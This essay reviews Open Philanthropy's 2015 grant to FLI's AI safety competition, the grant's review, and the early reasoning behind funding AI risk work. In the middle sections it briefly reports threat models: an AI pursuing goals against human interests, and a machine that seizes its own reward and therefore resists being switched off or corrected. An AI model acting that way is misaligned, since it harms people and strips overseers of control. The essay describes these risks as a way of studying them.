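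Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. GiveWell did not learn why, but suspected that pressure on budgets contributed and might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project was a $121,642 study of how to tell when such a network is going to be wrong. The gap mattered to Open Philanthropy because learning about deep learning had helped persuade Karnofsky that advanced AI might not be the transparent tool he had imagined in 2012.

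The final awards were also small. The largest of the 32 research project awards was Russell's $342,727, and 11 were for $100,000 or less. In 2017 Open Philanthropy noted with surprise that many three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. FLI had funded many researchers, but some received too little to do much with.

Open Philanthropy blamed itself for a misunderstanding over FLI's press release, which it had expected more time to review. It also decided to ask people in the relevant field to check the application process and messages to applicants before they went out in future competitions.

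### Personal ties

Many of the people involved knew one another. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who had returned to GiveWell and took part in decisions about the grant. Beckstead was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two proposals. Luke Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become a GiveWell analyst, and his successor at MIRI, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

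GiveWell disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. Bostrom's centre, MIRI's two projects and one from the Centre for Effective Altruism together received $1,918,980, about 29% of the listed total.

The competition had some protection against favouritism. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, the panel ranked them, and Open Philanthropy did not choose the winners alone. Its staff thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety. But Amodei, Open Philanthropy's adviser, sat on the panel, and FLI kept the outside reviewers' names confidential, so outsiders could not check the reviewers' independence. Open Philanthropy's staff, rather than the panel, decided how much to give after looking at the proposals that would benefit, and Beckstead took part in that decision despite his ties.

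None of this shows that a weak proposal won because of a friendship. But eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community that, according to the 2017 review, would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. A funder can easily find such applicants and has good reason to trust them, but funding them may change less than funding an academic who has never worked on safety.

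### The review of April 2017

Dewey had since joined Open Philanthropy, and the review is based largely on his and Lempel's impressions. Although both men were judging work they had helped to do, their conclusions were fairly modest. They mostly left projects unnamed to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

They thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy would probably not have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy. Dewey had low confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

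The grant's counterfactual impact depends on which projects would have gone unfunded without it. In 2015 GiveWell called it "very unlikely" that the competition would have funded them anyway. The reviewers were less sure in 2017. About eight winners had been below the funding threshold when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. At the average size of a research project grant, about $149,000, eight projects would cost $1.19 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave. But the reviewers thought the panel might have funded some of them by cutting other grants.

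Open Philanthropy had good evidence in 2015 that a review panel with less money could well have made every grant smaller. FLI had told the finalists in an email, which GiveWell quoted on its page about the grant, that reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. The earlier claim was therefore too confident.

The reviewers judged from the first-year reports that six of those eight projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is a reasonable record for early research, although the evidence came from the grantees' own accounts.

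Amodei argued for 11 proposals that probably would not have reached the second round without him. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. The panel rejected four others, and the remaining two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that his presence had helped. They are weaker evidence of this because he also sat on the panel, but it is reasonable to credit him with getting those proposals into the second round.

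The review was least encouraging about field-building, the main reason for the grant. The competition may have led AI researchers to consider safety work and made the subject more respectable. Russell also persuaded the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. But the competition would have gone ahead on Musk's money alone, and Open Philanthropy concluded that its funding had probably added relatively little to these effects. The extra money also funded only eight more of the nearly 300 applicants, raising the success rate from about 10% to 12%.

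### The cost in staff time

In 2017, Lempel believed that the benefits of taking part had justified the money, but he was less confident that they had justified the substantial time he spent on it. Karnofsky had been more critical in an update that GiveWell published in September 2015. He wrote that the staff could have spent less time investigating the grant, still recommended it, and made more progress on hiring someone for biosecurity, which had been their first priority in March. The grant was also well below the $5 million they had set as the minimum for a "big bet".

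Karnofsky was probably right that the investigation took too long for a grant of this size. But several of the clearest benefits came from staff time rather than the $1,186,000. Lempel fixed budgets and passed applicants' complaints to FLI, and Amodei kept some proposals from being eliminated in the first round. Open Philanthropy could have saved time by reading fewer proposals and leaving more of the decisions to FLI, but it might have lost some of these benefits.

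## The August 2015 investigation and the decision to go further

Open Philanthropy published its case for working on AI risk in August 2015, about a month after FLI announced the winners of its competition. The grant therefore came before the public argument for it, though staff had been studying the subject since January 2014. The report was a shallow investigation, and Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* later called it a "first brief look". It drew heavily on advice from Steinhardt and from Amodei, who by then worked in Silicon Valley at the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu.

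### Loss of control and misuse

Open Philanthropy was concerned about two kinds of risk. One was loss of control, in which a powerful AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. The other was misuse, in which a government or another group uses AI for war or social control.

The staff called the argument about loss of control "highly speculative" but gave several reasons for finding it plausible. One was that humans evolved from their hominid ancestors in a relatively short time, so the gain in intelligence may be small on some absolute scale, yet it produced a species that has transformed the biosphere. A machine only slightly more intelligent than people might also have enormous effects. The staff had not documented the facts behind this argument. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much intelligence improved, and some of humanity's power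 comes from knowledge that people accumulated over generations.

The reasons from engineering were better. Steinhardt contrasted AI with a bridge, which has only a few jobs, such as not falling down. Engineers can predict whether a bridge will do those jobs from properties such as tensile strength. Nobody knew of a similarly short list of properties that would make an AI safe across all the tasks people might give it. Trial and error might not help either, because a machine could change before anyone finished testing it if it learned from experience and ran much faster than a person.

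People were also already handing tasks to automated systems they could not follow. Such systems were involved in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Finally, machine learning had progressed much further in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring appropriate goals, so more capable machines would not necessarily have better goals. None of these reasons depends on the runaway self-improvement that Dietterich doubted.

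The staff's examples of misuse included governments using machine learning to search surveillance data, and cyberattacks on the growing number of everyday devices connected to the internet. They also imagined an AI that manages a country's military strategy. If one country expected a rival to obtain such a system, nuclear deterrence between them could become less stable. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to address. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on misuse, but Open Philanthropy judged it potentially as important as loss of control. That comparison came from a conversation with Amodei, who then approved the paragraph, so it was largely one adviser's view.

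Solving the value alignment problem would not prevent misuse, because a dictator could still use a machine that reliably does what its owner wants. FLI's competition had mostly funded technical projects, so Open Philanthropy's first grant probably did little about misuse, which the organization soon described as potentially just as important.

### What the staff were unsure of

Open Philanthropy was unsure about all the things that would have to happen before people lost control of an AI. Nobody knew when machines would match human intelligence. Losing control also seemed to require a machine that could reason about many subjects. An AI that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, for example, has no skill at strategy or persuasion. Narrow systems like this might change the world so much that the risks would look quite different by the time a general one existed.

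The machine would also have to be an agent rather than a tool, and tools might be developed first and change the situation. Karnofsky had made this a central objection to MIRI's work in 2012, but in the August 2015 investigation it was one of several uncertainties.

Progress might also be slow. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. A machine with a bad goal might also do something fairly harmless, such as setting its own reward to the maximum. By May 2016 Karnofsky was describing this behaviour as a danger, because a machine that has seized control of its reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it back.

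The staff said they had looked fairly extensively for sophisticated arguments against preparing for these risks. They were largely unconvinced by what they found, and considered *The Myth of AI*, an Edge.org discussion of *Superintelligence*, representative of it. They agreed with Russell that many critics were attacking the idea of a conscious machine with hostile emotions, when the worry was about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. They did not answer the critics one by one, but referred readers to a fuller set of replies collected by Luke Muehlhauser, which they had not examined closely. Muehlhauser was MIRI's former director, so a sceptical reader would have wanted a more independent source.

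Open Philanthropy gave no probability of its own for loss of control. It concluded that the plausibility of the risk, the extreme uncertainty and the very large stakes together favoured preparing. Like Karnofsky's 2014 note, this reasoning leaves open whether early research would help.

### The size of the field

The report listed five organisations working on AI risk. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2013. CSER, FLI and Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have figures. Even these small sums overstate the spending on AI, because the Future of Humanity Institute also studied other threats to humanity. People with substantial expertise in machine learning did very little of the work.

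Researchers had many topics to study. Amodei and Steinhardt suggested work on systems that learn people's values, recognise when their own predictions may be wrong, make decisions that people can understand, and keep working when circumstances change. FLI's call for proposals distinguished verification, which concerns whether a system meets its formal requirements, from validity, which concerns whether a system that meets them still behaves badly, as the paperclip machine would.

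Open Philanthropy argued that such work could make progress, citing how little of it existed, researchers' calls for more, its advisers' intuition that success could reduce the danger, and the nearly $100 million that applicants had requested from FLI. The requests are good evidence that academics would do the work if someone paid them. But academics have reason to apply for money whether or not the work would make advanced AI safer, so the requests are poor evidence that it would.

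### Would early work be redundant?

The staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. One objection to funding anything in 2015 was therefore that other people might do the most important work later, when they understood the danger better.

One of Open Philanthropy's replies was that the danger might be closer. Many researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a 10% chance that, within 10 years, machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Open Philanthropy had not vetted these judgments and did not know how much weight to give them, but the reply holds even if the probability is modest. If early work is useful only when AI arrives soon, and the chance of that is 10%, the work has a tenth of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive soon, which could still be a lot.

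The staff also argued that a mature research effort takes years to build and might need to exist long before advanced AI does. This is the better reply, because it holds even if AI is decades away. A funder who starts late can buy computers quickly but can't hire experienced researchers who don't yet exist. The argument does depend on early grants bringing people into the field, and the FLI grant probably did little to achieve that.

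Their other reply was that the research might help with nearer problems such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment. But the more a project helps with current problems, the more likely it is that someone else will pay for it. Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) describes a conversation that month about a more useful question, which was whether there was computer security research that seemed unimportant in the near term, would matter once AI was far more capable, and might take decades. Such research avoids the objection, because nobody else has a reason to do it yet and it can't wait.

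The guess about timing now looks too late. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that many experts have shortened their forecasts and that AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution may arrive within a few years. It cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and revenue growth at the leading companies. No machine could do most human jobs by 2025, which was the likely outcome under a 10% forecast. But "a couple of decades" from 2015 meant 2035 or later. If the newer forecasts are right, researchers who started in 2015 had little more than a decade to prepare, and the case for waiting was weaker than it seemed.

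### Would funding lead to premature regulation?

Open Philanthropy believed that people understood the risks and the policy options too poorly for anyone to advocate regulation yet. It worried that drawing attention to AI risk might lead to regulation anyway, but guessed that its funding was more likely to have the opposite effect. It expected careful study of policy to make unwarranted rules less likely and to improve any rules that governments did adopt. Technical research seemed especially safe, because the public might feel less need for regulation if it saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously.

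The staff offered no example from another technology to support these guesses. They admitted that technical research could also draw attention to safety problems and so increase demand for regulation. The only mistake they considered was regulating too early or without good reason. Visible safety research could also delay needed regulation if it reassures the public before it has made AI any safer.

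Karnofsky was more worried in May 2016, when he wrote for Open Philanthropy that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage and that premature regulation was "already a live risk". People paid by a funder to discuss misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. This undermines the earlier assumption that more attention to policy would be thoughtful. Karnofsky's answer was to look for institutions that could give credible public advice on whether and when to regulate, even if they argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

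### Beckstead's model of faster progress

Research on AI safety can also make AI more capable, as one of the papers from Russell's project probably did. Open Philanthropy was planning to fund science as well, and wanted to know which fields might be dangerous to speed up, starting with AI. A common argument is that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But advanced AI, if developed safely, might help people prevent other catastrophes, and the sooner it arrives, the less time they spend exposed to those risks.

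In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) compared the two effects using a survey from a 2008 conference at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead assumed that the other 14 points were spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and that safely developed AI would make the remaining risk from other causes negligible.

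On these assumptions, other causes contribute 14 ÷ 85, or about 0.165 points of risk a year, and AI that arrives a year sooner removes one year of it. The risk from AI can therefore rise by 0.165 points, from 5% to about 5.165%, before the earlier arrival does more harm than good. This is an increase of 3.29% of its original value. If AI arrives X years sooner, the general formula is:

break-even increase in AI risk = (X ÷ 85) × (risk from other causes ÷ risk from AI)

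The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else:

| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | Break-even increase, 1 year sooner | Break-even increase, 10 years sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth as large | 11.76% | 117.65% |
| 5 to 14 (the survey) | 3.29% | 32.94% |
| Equal | 1.18% | 11.76% |
| Three times as large | 0.39% | 3.92% |
| Ten times as large | 0.12% | 1.18% |

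The model does not predict how much AI risk would rise, because Beckstead could not think of a simple and reasonable way to estimate that. He instead gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk on average. This is less than the 0.165 points saved, so faster progress would make extinction less likely in this example.

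Small changes to the example reverse its conclusion. If 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.167 points, slightly more than it saved. The conclusion also reverses if halving the risk still takes 20 years but each year of research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk rather than a fixed number of points. Losing one year then raises AI risk by 3.53%, just above the break-even figure of 3.29%. These calculations support Beckstead's conclusion that the net effect of faster progress was unclear.

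He also listed eight limitations. The assumption that other risks are spread evenly over time is particularly doubtful, because risks from new technologies are small now and will probably peak later. The benefit of earlier AI depends on the risk in the particular years it would make safer. For example, if AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) in 2060, speeding up AI would not reduce the danger from such manufacturing. AI also might not remove the other dangers, since nuclear weapons would remain destructive.

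Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's numbers and guessed that its respondents were unusually worried about catastrophes. The model also covers only extinction, and leaves out how the pace of progress might affect which country or organisation gets advanced AI first. Eleven people commented on a draft, including Bostrom, Dewey and Karnofsky, though Beckstead cautioned that they did not necessarily agree with it.

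The model is too uncertain to justify funding faster AI progress, but it weakens the claim that a safety grant must be harmful if some of its results make AI more capable.

### A higher priority in September 2015

In a GiveWell update published on 17 September 2015, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI risk. In March the staff had not known how crowded the cause was, but the competition persuaded them that there was a strong case for more money. The competition was useful evidence, though FLI had created part of the shortage by holding back $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

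The staff had also changed their minds about needing a specialist. They now thought that interest in the field and the number of projects were growing so quickly that following it might be a full-time job. Open Philanthropy contracted Daniel Dewey, who had helped run FLI's competition, to survey the field and find out what was missing. Karnofsky said Dewey might later become a programme officer, and hoped to decide within six months whether to hire someone full-time for AI. The search for a biosecurity specialist also remained a top priority.

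Open Philanthropy was relying on Dewey, who knew the field well but had ties to three of its main organisations: FLI, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, where he had been a research associate. He got the permanent job, and in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) he introduced himself as the programme officer in charge of the subject.

### A major priority in May 2016

Karnofsky also changed his mind during 2015 about how soon AI might transform the world. In May 2016 he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This term was broader than "superintelligence", so narrow systems that changed the world could be part of the reason to work on AI risk. The August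 2015 report had treated the possibility that such systems would change the world first as a reason to doubt the usual picture of the danger.

In his post for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He could think of no other development that was as likely to change the world so much in that time and had such a large gap between its best and worst outcomes. He did not think a catastrophic accident was highly likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough for the risk to matter. He acknowledged that outsiders could not fully check his forecast because he could not publish everything behind it.

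The cause still looked neglected to him. Most of the organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. Musk had turned his attention and significant funding to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research company, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to give significant weight to the argument that future AI would be too different from today's for current technical work to be relevant. This is a stronger version of the redundancy objection, because it implies that early work would be useless even if nobody repeated it later. He gave this argument less weight once he thought AI might arrive within 20 years, since methods would have less time to change. Conversations about specific technical problems had also convinced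 him that plenty of work was worth doing however long AI took. One problem was how to design a learning system that pursues a real goal without tampering with the signal that measures its success.

Open Philanthropy had also asked 35 AI researchers to discuss its plans and had spoken to 25 of them. It had made a particular effort to reach sceptics but met fewer strong ones than it expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. This is weak support for the decision, because most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject, a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and researchers have some reason to be agreeable to a possible funder.

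Karnofsky saw "much room for debate" in the decision. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views, and that AI companies and researchers might do all the useful work without Open Philanthropy's help. Few projects were ready for funding, so the larger "bet" on AI was mainly of senior staff time, and he planned to review it in about a year. Coefficient Giving later committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in 2026 was on track to commit more than $1 billion.
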